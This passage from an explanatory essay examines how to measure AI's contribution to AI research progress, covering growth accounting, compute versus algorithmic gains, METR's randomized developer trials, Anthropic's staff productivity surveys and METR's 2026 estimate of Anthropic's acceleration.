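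Abramovitz also warned that the usual statistics undercounted the inputs. For example, they left out spending on education, health and research, which raises later output. Jorgenson and Griliches went much further in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), arguing that measuring the inputs accurately would leave almost no residual. The table shows how their estimates for the United States from 1945 to 1965 changed with each successive correction.

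| Correction added | Output growth (% a year) | Input growth (% a year) | Residual (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Better weights for combining goods and inputs | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Prices of investment goods | 3.59 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| How intensively people use machines and labour | 3.59 | 2.57 | 0.96 |
| Different types of capital | 3.59 | 2.97 | 0.58 |
| Workers' schooling | 3.59 | 3.47 | 0.10 |

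The inputs explained 52.4% of growth before Jorgenson and Griliches corrected their measurements and 96.7% after. They did not conclude that knowledge was unimportant. They argued that people have to pay for knowledge as they pay for other capital, so its growth follows the same economic laws.

In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*, the economist Edward Denison compared Jorgenson and Griliches's estimates with his own. For 1950 to 1962, his residual was 1.37 points a year and theirs was 0.30. Starting in 1945 also made their residual unusually small, since a 1948 start would have raised it from 0.10 to 0.74. The largest reason for the disagreement was the correction for how intensively people used machines. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2021), Jorgenson and Griliches later revised their study and gave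 productivity a much larger share of growth.

The same correction would matter for an AI laboratory. Suppose a laboratory buys 50% more chips, and better code raises the share of their capacity in use from 30% to 40%. The laboratory can now do twice as much computation. An evaluator who counts chips will put the gain from better code in the residual, but one who counts computation will attribute the whole increase to compute. If an AI agent wrote the code, the second evaluator will record AI's contribution as compute. Similarly, an evaluator who counts AI agents as staff will record their contribution as labour.

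The residual is therefore not an estimate of AI's contribution, because some of that contribution may be in the inputs and the residual also includes every good idea that people had without AI.

### Which weights to use for AI research

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) applied this approach to AI research, using computing capacity and the number of people in relevant occupations as inputs. They took the weights from American research organisations, where pay makes up about 80% of the value produced and capital the other 20%. Computing capacity doubles about every two years, so its contribution, which is capacity raised to the power 0.2, doubles every ten years. That is close to the rate at which AI papers and patents grew. With the weight for the whole American economy, 0.45, the contribution would double every four and a half years.

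Scores on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers grew. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest they may have underestimated the growth of compute, because they assumed AI research always used the same fraction of the country's computing capacity. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's fraction of computing capacity rose too, the model's residual wrongly includes the effect of the missing compute.

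Income shares from research in general may also be the wrong weights for AI. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated the weights using the performance of 151 computer-vision models, each model's compute, and its authors' skill, inferred from publication records. Their results imply that research with such models would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. They could separate the effects of compute and skill because some papers had a lot of one and little of the other. But if the most skilled researchers also attract the most compute, the estimates may attribute some of the effect of skill to compute.

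Suppose a laboratory's research output grows by 60% a year, its compute by 80% and its staff by 20%, with all rates measured in logarithms so that they can be added. With a weight of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for staff, the inputs account for 32 of the 60 points and leave 28 unexplained. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.45 and 0.55, they account for 47 points and leave 13 unexplained, less than half as much, even though the laboratory is the same.

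It is also hard to decide what counts as AI. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2025), Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues studied American labour productivity growth, which rose from 0.8% a year between 2012 and 2017 to 2.0% a year between 2017 and 2024. Using growth accounting, they found that software and software research contributed half of the increase, and argued that AI was already visible in the statistics. But their measure covers all software, much of it unrelated to AI, so AI's contribution could be much smaller.

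### Compute and algorithms

Researchers who study AI progress usually divide it into growth in training compute and *software progress*, which means getting more out of the same compute through better algorithms or data. A method that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute has an efficiency gain of 3.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is a well-known attempt to measure this. They fitted a statistical model that relates how well a language model predicts text to its size, the amount of its training data and its date. They counted improvement over time that size and data did not explain as algorithmic progress, so their measure is also a residual. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by two-thirds each year. They still concluded that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms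 to the total improvement between 2012 and 2023.

An article in Epoch AI's newsletter shows how uncertain such estimates still are. With updated data, the 95% interval for Ho's estimate of a threefold annual improvement runs from 1.5 to 64, and across several studies the intervals extend from 1.1 to 300. The author, who co-wrote some of those studies, guesses the true rate is around 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. These are the author's views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole.

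One reason for the uncertainty is that researchers have few models to compare. A common method is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that rate over twelve months gives an annual improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Other estimates assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who works on these estimates, argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate in one study might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

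Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Companies now filter their training data heavily and use other AI models to write some of it. They also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if we count only the small model's training, but there is no gain if we also count the teacher's, which brings the total to 103%. The fair figure depends on how many other uses the teacher has. Jorgenson and Griliches had the same kind of problem with capital.

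### A method whose value grows with compute

A single figure for a method's efficiency gain assumes that the method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests this assumption by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the gain from the transformer was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, roughly the scale of large models, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

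Between the two measured points, compute increases 30-fold and the efficiency gain about 4.1-fold, so the gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. A company that quadruples its training compute every year would therefore appear to improve its software about 1.8-fold a year (4^0.42), even if it invented nothing and just kept using the transformer in larger and larger models.

This also means the transformer has no fixed share of the credit. Suppose progress begins with an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and ends with a transformer at 10²³. Compute grows by 8 orders of magnitude. The transformer adds another 0.8 if introduced at the small scale, or 4.3 if introduced at the large one. The total improvement in effective compute is 12.3 orders of magnitude, so the transformer's share is 6.5% if it comes first and 35% if it comes last. Compute and the transformer are complementary causes, and a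 Shapley value would only average the two figures.

The measured gain also depends on the reference point. Most of the gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined added very little. Researchers who compare the newest models with an LSTM will therefore find an enormous gain, but they will find only a small one if they compare the same models with a well-balanced transformer.

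The experiments behind these results were small, using at most 10¹⁸ operations each, so the figure for large models comes from extending the trend by a factor of at least 100,000. The study also leaves out improvements in *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and takes its estimate for better data from other research. Its overall rate of 2.23 times a year is far below the newsletter author's guess of 10.

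If the finding holds at larger scales, some of what looks like new software progress may come from running old methods on more chips, without any new discovery by AI or staff. And if an AI agent discovers a method that works better at larger scales, the measured value of its discovery will rise whenever the company buys more compute.

### Inputs that rise together

An evaluator might hope to separate the causes with a *regression*, a calculation that finds the weights that best fit past data. Let P be a company's rate of progress, C its compute and U its use of AI, and suppose that

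log P = constant + a·log C + b·log U.

The regression cannot separate a from b if compute and AI use both grow at steady exponential rates. Suppose compute (C) quadruples every year and AI use (U) doubles. With logarithms to base 2, log C rises by 2 a year and log U by 1, so log P, the logarithm of the rate of progress, rises by 2a + b. If the rate of progress doubles every year, the data show only that 2a + b = 1.

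| Weight on compute (a) | Weight on AI use (b) | AI's share of the rise in log P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

Every row fits the data perfectly. Another ten years of data would not help if compute and AI use stayed on the same lines.

Real inputs don't follow perfectly straight lines, and the deviations give some information about each input's separate effect. But when two inputs have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, an evaluator would need about 50 times as many observations for the same precision, and a company releases only a few important models a year.

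Growth in one input may also cause growth in another. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, slower hardware progress would have slowed software progress too. At an AI company, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and they give staff a reason to use AI more. Capability and AI use would therefore rise together even if AI did nothing to speed up research.

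Many other things changed after 2024, when AI tools started to become useful for research. AI companies bought more compute for both experiments and training, and hired more researchers and engineers. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Companies also began training models to reason through a problem before answering. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the early reasoning models were about as good as ordinary models with ten times the training compute.

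Sometimes one of these inputs stops following the trend. According to the newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. That makes training compute an unlikely explanation for the improvement, and METR excluded it as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI, experiment compute, new staff, better data or new training methods.

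### The delay before a tool affects a model

A model can benefit only from AI that was used before it was finished. Researchers choose a model's design, prepare its data and run small experiments months before its release, using the AI tools they have at the time. If this work takes place nine months before release on average, and AI use doubles every six months, the researchers used only about a third as much AI as staff use on the day the model comes out. An evaluator who compares the new model with AI use on that day will therefore overestimate how much AI was used to develop it.

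Any model Anthropic released in August 2026 owed much of its capability to earlier work, so the jump in AL4 work since February probably explains little of the model's improvement. The full effect of the jump should appear in later models, but by then the company will also have more chips and staff.

If AI use doubles at regular intervals, a regression can't find the length of the delay between AI use and its effect on research progress. Replacing each AI-use figure with the one from nine months earlier lowers its logarithm by the same amount at every date, which changes only the regression's constant term. A delay is easier to see when AI use jumps suddenly, but delays differ from one task to another. An AI agent that makes training code run faster can save compute the same day. A better way of preparing data has to wait for the next large training run, and a company may hold back a finished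 model for months of safety tests.

### Giving and removing access

A better way to separate the causes is to find a change in AI use that is unrelated to changes in computing power, money or staff. A company could give a new AI tool to some teams in January and to the rest in April. Suppose the teams with the tool go from 10 to 14 experiments a month, while those without it go from 10 to 12 because new chips arrived. The chips reached everyone, so we can subtract the second group's increase of 2 from the first group's increase of 4 and attribute the remaining 2 experiments to the tool. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. Choosing the January teams at random makes that assumption plausible, but giving the tool to the most enthusiastic teams first does not.

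Even choosing at random which teams get the tool can give the wrong answer for the company as a whole, because the teams share chips. Suppose every team would have run 13 experiments a month without the tool, and the teams that get it take computing time from the others. Teams with the tool now run 14 and the others run 12. The comparison again shows a gain of 2, but the company runs no more experiments than before. The comparison understates the gain if teams with the tool share useful discoveries, since that also speeds up the teams without it.

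A sudden loss of access to a tool can show how much people depend on it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries after a regulator's order made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy in spring 2023. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of software to get around the block increased. Part of the fall may therefore have been time spent looking for a way around the block, and the recovery doesn't show that ChatGPT made no difference, since some programmers may have regained access.

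An outage at an AI company would be hard to interpret for similar reasons. During a three-hour outage, researchers can read papers or hold meetings planned for later, then catch up on their coding the next day. Their output during those hours would make AI look more important than it is, while their output for the week could make it look unimportant. If the outage also affects customers, engineers will spend time on repairs. An outage lasting several months would be much more informative about the company's progress, but no company would choose one just to measure AI's contribution.

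Evaluators can also compare teams that already use AI to different degrees. This takes few resources and can cover years of records, but teams differ in many other ways. The best researchers may adopt new tools first, or a team may use AI heavily because its results are easy to check. Adjusting for staff numbers and compute would help if evaluators can measure them, but talent or an unusually promising project is much harder to adjust for. The comparison also misses anything AI does for all the teams equally, such as improving the code they share.

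### Removing one method at a time

Access experiments measure research output, but they don't show which discoveries improved the final model. Researchers test that with *ablation*, in which they remove one method, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. Because everything else stays the same, the difference is the effect of that method in that model.

The developers of Stockfish, a chess program, estimate how much each change adds to the program's playing strength. Epoch AI converts these gains into an equivalent amount of extra computing time, which separates software improvements from hardware improvements. It also compared the gains with the number of tests the developers ran, and estimated that each doubling of total research effort made the program about 1.8 times as efficient. Few other areas of software have such detailed records.

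Removing one method at a time can still mislead, because methods interact. Suppose a model scores 50 without two data filters, 58 with either one, and 60 with both. Removing either filter lowers the score by only 2 points, since the other catches most of the same bad data. Added together, these drops suggest that the filters are worth 4 points, but removing both would lower the score by 10. If the filters worked only in combination, removing either one would lower the score by 10, and the drops would add up to 20, twice the filters' actual effect.

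To find every interaction, researchers would have to train a model with each possible combination of methods. Ten methods have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for large models. Researchers therefore run most ablations, which test a model with a method removed, on small models, where a method like the transformer looks much less valuable than it does at full scale. They also have to adjust the remaining settings after each removal. Otherwise, the model may get worse just because its settings suited the complete recipe, and they will overestimate the value of the method they removed.

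An ablation does not show whether a person or an AI found a method. A company could record which ideas came from AI, but it would still need to estimate when its researchers would have found them without AI.

An experiment that varies both AI access and compute would come closest to filling in the invented company's table. The company could randomly divide its teams into four groups, so that one gets both the new tool and extra compute, one gets only the tool, one gets only the compute, and one gets neither. Comparing the groups would show how much the tool and the compute each add alone and how much more they add together. But it would show this only for teams, and only for as long as the company was willing to leave some researchers without the tool.

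## What trials and staff surveys can show

METR has run a simpler version of that experiment, with individual tasks instead of teams (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In early 2025, it recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real jobs on their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose other tools or none. They reported their hours, usually recorded their screens, and earned $150 an hour.

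The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after completing 246 tasks they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. This is a speed-up factor of 0.84, compared with the 1.25 implied by the developers' own estimate. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

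The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero, but a 20% saving is far outside that range. The raw averages differ by 34%, partly because random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the group with AI. Becker and colleagues adjusted the estimate for this using the developers' forecasts of each task's difficulty.

The result is weak evidence about other kinds of programming. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects contained over a million lines of code. They knew many things about the code that nobody had written down for an AI to read. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues thought AI might help much more on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even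 these developers. The slowdown is now a historical finding about early tools. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what happened matters more for the surveys that AI companies still use, although nobody knows whether it is as large today.

### Why the second trial gave a weaker answer

METR started a new trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It reduced the pay to $50 an hour and used a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) reported the following estimates in February 2026. The speed-up factors are converted from the changes in time.

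| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up, but both new intervals include zero. A more basic problem was that more developers were refusing to take part in a study that would make them work without AI. This is the main reason Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

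Random assignment makes a comparison fair among the people and tasks in a trial, but it can't correct for those that never enter it. Suppose AI would save five developers half their time and another five only 10%. The average saving across all ten is 30%. If three of the first five refuse to take part, a trial of the remaining seven would find an average saving of about 21%.

Developers who do take part can also withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had done so because they didn't want to do those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would cut three of them to 1 hour and the other seven to 9 hours, reducing the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If she submits only the other seven, the trial will measure a saving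 of 10%. That is correct for those seven jobs, and a larger trial with the same kind of tasks would only measure the 10% more precisely.

Tasks left unfinished after random assignment cause a different problem, because the two groups are no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours by hand and half take 10, and AI halves the time for both. The averages are 6 hours without AI and 3 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks they have to do by hand, the average without AI falls to 4.7 hours, and the apparent saving falls from 50% to 36%. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as in the first trial, could remove some of this bias.

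Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If someone gives a job to an AI agent, works on something else for 50 minutes and then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the job could count as 10 minutes or an hour. Unlike refusals and withheld tasks, this problem could bias the estimate in either direction.

METR thinks its raw estimates are probably lower bounds. To see how much the withheld tasks might matter, suppose they made up a fifth of the new developers' work, measured in hours without AI, and that AI would have cut the time they took by 80%. AI would then save 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 80%, or 19%, of the time for all their work, a speed-up factor of about 1.24. That is much more than 1.04 but far below the factors people report in surveys. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed up work materially. Both intervals include zero,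 so this conclusion relies heavily on interviews with the developers and on the likely direction of the bias.

METR is considering other designs, but each has a weakness. It could assign AI by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses it for everything or for nothing. Developers would then gain nothing by withholding particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to refuse, and the estimate would be less precise. It could pay more for a shorter and more intensive trial, which might persuade those people to take part. Or it could give everyone the same task. Google did this in 2024 with 96 of its engineers, and Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI cut the time for one complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Developers can't withhold a task that the researchers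 choose, but the result then depends on that choice, and Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming the figure applies elsewhere.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

The published figures for individual productivity gains inside Anthropic come from asking employees. Early in 2026, the company surveyed 16 of them about Claude Opus 4.6. Todd reports that their median estimate was that the model made them 2 times as productive, and the mean was 2.5 times.

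Most of Anthropic's other tests had saturated, so its February risk report relied mainly on the same survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could replace an entry-level (L4) researcher within three months, with only modest improvements to the software around it.

In May 2026, METR criticised this use of the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It objected most strongly to the answer options, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low even if all 16 chose this option. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

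The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title included "ASL 4", the safety level at issue, and staff read in the first sentence that their answers would help the company decide whether the model had reached that level. The main question was in a table about abilities that Anthropic did not expect to see within three months. METR considered this a minor problem but recommended more neutral wording.

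Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question again, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

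A more general flaw in the follow-up was that Anthropic contacted only people whose answers suggested a higher risk. Some of the other 11 might have misunderstood the question too, and a conversation might have led them to raise their estimates. Correcting mistakes in only one direction biases the total even if every correction is right. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use.

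In March 2026, Anthropic asked a larger group about Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that the median estimate from 130 employees was a fourfold increase in output, and that Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research complained that outsiders knew almost nothing about how Anthropic ran the survey, including the exact question and how long people spent on it. Redwood's own rough guess was that AI helped Anthropic's staff about as much as working 1.55 times as fast would.

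The highest figure comes from informal Slack polls in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae describes the same result as working up to 12 times faster, which is a different claim if people now spend some time on less valuable tasks. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into them.

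| Date | Model | Source of the estimate | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey of 16 staff | 2x (median) |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Poll of 130 staff | 4x (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Staff self-reports | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | Informal Slack polls | About 12x (average) |

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

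Someone who does a job with AI never sees how long the same job would have taken without it. They can compare it with other jobs, but these vary so much in length that personal experience is a poor guide to how much time AI saves. The 16 developers in METR's first trial completed about 15 tasks each, and the confidence interval for their combined results extended roughly 18 percentage points either side of the estimate. The interval for one developer, with a sixteenth of the data, would be about four times as wide, or more than 70 points either side. So even a developer who remembered every task perfectly could not have told a 20% saving from a 20% slowdown.

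The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. They find out how long a task took every time they finish one, but they never find out how much difference AI made.

Work that takes less effort can also seem to take less time. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were slower because they had traded speed for ease, but such a trade could still help to explain why they didn't notice the slowdown.

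Even a perfect memory would not be enough if AI has changed what people do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else. AI now makes her coding ten times as fast, and she still spends 20 hours on each. There are at least three reasonable answers to the question of how much AI helps her:

- This week's work would have taken 200 + 20 = 220 hours without AI, so she is 5.5 times as fast.
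- Her old week's work would now take 2 + 20 = 22 hours instead of 40, so she is 1.8 times as fast.
- In the simplest version of Kwa's model, her work is √10, or about 3.2, times as valuable.

The first answer overvalues the extra code, as in the earlier example where a researcher made sixty charts instead of ten. But it may be the easiest to give, because she can see this week's work and has to reconstruct the old week from memory. METR suspects that many people answer Anthropic's surveys this way.

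METR tried to avoid this problem in its own survey of 349 technical workers by asking about value as well as speed. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves working without AI the team would need to replace them. They also estimated what fraction of the value would remain without AI. If work of equal value would take twice as long without AI, about half the value should remain. But the answers about months and fractions implied noticeably different gains, so people can apparently contradict their own estimates within minutes.

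METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in quantity or speed. The group was very small and chosen for its extreme answers, so it doesn't show how much a typical respondent exaggerates.

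### From a researcher to a company

Even if every employee correctly reported working four times as fast with AI, the company would not necessarily progress four times as fast. Even in a small team, the average of individual speedups can overstate the team's speedup. Suppose two people work on a project one after the other, for a week each. If AI makes the first four times as fast and the second no faster, their average speedup is 2.5, but the project takes 1.25 weeks instead of 2, so it is only 1.6 times as fast. The second person is the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes.

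AI can also save one person time while taking up other people's. If an engineer uses AI to write a long report in an hour instead of a day, and five colleagues each need an extra hour to read it, the company loses most of the time he saved. He can truthfully say that he wrote it eight times as fast, and his colleagues may not connect their extra hour of reading with AI.

It also matters whether AI makes people faster or provides the equivalent of more people. Redwood Research distinguishes *serial* acceleration, where everyone works X times as fast, from *parallel* acceleration, where the company has X times as many employees. Parallel acceleration is much less useful, because some steps have to wait for others and a larger staff needs more coordination. Someone who runs three agents at once might say that AI lets them do the work of four people, but a company can't treat that person as working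 four times as fast.

Redwood Research also estimates how a correct serial factor would affect a company's progress. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, a factor of 4 for staff makes AI R&D about 4^0.55, or 2.15, times as fast if the supply of chips stays the same. About a third of AI progress comes from using more computing power to train the models themselves, which faster researchers don't affect. The company's overall speed-up factor is then

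s = (2/3) × X^0.55 + 1/3,

where X is the factor for staff. With X = 4, this gives about 1.75. Redwood Research is unsure about the exponent and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies this range to its own estimate for Anthropic and to three of the survey results.

| Factor for staff (X) | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
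| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

If the factor of 12 from October were a correct serial factor, AI would be making the company progress 1.7 to 4.1 times as fast. Suppose instead that staff compared the time their current work takes with the time it would take by hand, and that they divide their time like the researcher in the example. If AI speeds up the coding half of their work by a factor of g, they would report (g + 1)/2. An answer of 12 then means g is 23 and their work is √23, or about 4.8, times as valuable. Redwood Research's formula turns this into a speed-up of about 1.9 for the company. The calculation combines two rough models and is not an estimate for Anthropic, but it shows how employees could honestly report a factor of 12 at a company that AI has made less than twice as fast.

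Anthropic seems to discount its survey results even more. It estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it was observing, or roughly 40x on the March survey. Under Redwood Research's formula, 5.3x would be enough. The two figures are compatible if survey answers greatly exceed the serial factor in the formula. If Anthropic meant that its staff would really have to work 40 times as fast, it must be using a very different model of how labour affects progress. Redwood Research asked the company which it meant.

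### What surveys can still contribute

Surveys cost far less than trials, and a company can repeat them with every new model. They can cover work that is hard to randomise, such as choosing a research direction, and people can answer without giving up their AI tools. They also provide evidence about models that only the company's own staff can use. Redwood Research is sceptical of the 4x figure, but it considers a careful survey one of the best available ways to find out how much such models help.

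A larger sample doesn't correct a shared misunderstanding. Going from 16 respondents to 130 reduces the random error by a factor of about 2.9, but if everyone overestimates their gain by half, the average will be too high by half as well. METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity, because they may be better able to judge how much value employees produce. Redwood Research would most like to hear from employees who understand how the definitions of a productivity gain differ, even if they don't represent the staff as a whole. This seems sensible when most of the error comes from misunderstanding the question, though people with a strong interest in AI forecasting may share other biases.

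The trend in the answers may be more informative than their level. If people always report twice their true gain, a rise in their answers from 2x to 4x means the true gain also doubled, from 1x to 2x. Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence of a trend because the number of respondents, the kind of survey and probably the wording changed between early 2026 and October.

Even repeating the same survey could exaggerate the trend. In the researcher example, an answer of 6x corresponds to work about 3.3 times as valuable, and an answer of 12x to work 4.8 times as valuable. The reported gain doubles while the real one rises by less than 50%, because the answer includes more and more code that nobody would have written by hand. The survey would still correctly show an increase.

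Beliefs about AI can affect the trend as well. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR suspects this is because they knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If knowing about one study can lower people's answers, months of news about rapid progress could raise them even if their work had not changed.

METR would like to survey the same people again. In spring 2026, its respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Asking them again in 2027 would show whether the gain they then report matches their prediction, and whether their estimate for 2026 has changed. A large change in the 2026 estimate would be a reason to distrust the figures, though consistent answers wouldn't prove them right.

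Another approach is to attach real consequences to survey answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools, but METR gives this little weight because the question was hypothetical and employers receive most of the benefit of more productive staff. It suggests asking employers the same question, and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. People would then have a reason to think harder about their answers, and if METR chose at random who lost access, it could compare the work of people with and without AI.

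## METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration

METR based its November 2026 assessment on company records rather than a trial, so nobody at Anthropic had to stop using AI for it. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR's staff use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

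uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German translation of METR's summary, lists what Anthropic provided. It included figures for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and for reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. METR also received the amount of training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny adds data on headcount and AI usage.

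METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in compute, so something else would have had to grow remarkably fast to cause one. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a lot, although they still disagreed among themselves.

### A fitted trend, a judgement and a guess

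METR published three numbers that are easy to run together.

| What METR estimated | Figure | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, relative to growth before | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x (95% confidence interval) | Statistical fit |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2x | 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR | Judgement |
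| Part of the current acceleration that is due to AI | Perhaps 80% | "A majority", with substantial uncertainty | Guess |

The 1.9 is the rate at which AECI scores rose after October 2025 divided by the rate before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. At the ends of the interval, the past year's progress would equal about a year and a half or nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate.

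A confidence interval of this kind describes how precisely a few scattered scores determine the slopes. It doesn't account for the possibility that the trends aren't straight lines or that the index measures the wrong thing. METR took such doubts into account in its overall judgement of about 2x, which is presumably why the range it gave, 1.3 to 3, extends further in both directions. That range isn't a second confidence interval, because METR didn't calculate it with a formula.

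The two figures also cover different periods. The AECI slope is an average over the year since October 2025, while the judgement is about Anthropic's pace at the end of that year. If progress was still speeding up during the year, the present pace would be above that average.

The 80% is the least certain of the three, and it refers only to the present. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that the majority of the acceleration as of October 2026 "is due to AI", with AI's contribution growing over time. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Suppose Anthropic progressed at 1.5 times the old rate in the first half of the year, with AI responsible for 0.2 of the added 0.5, and at twice the old rate in the second half, with AI responsible for 0.8 of the added 1. AI's share of the acceleration would be 80% now, but AI would account for only 67% of the year's extra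 progress.

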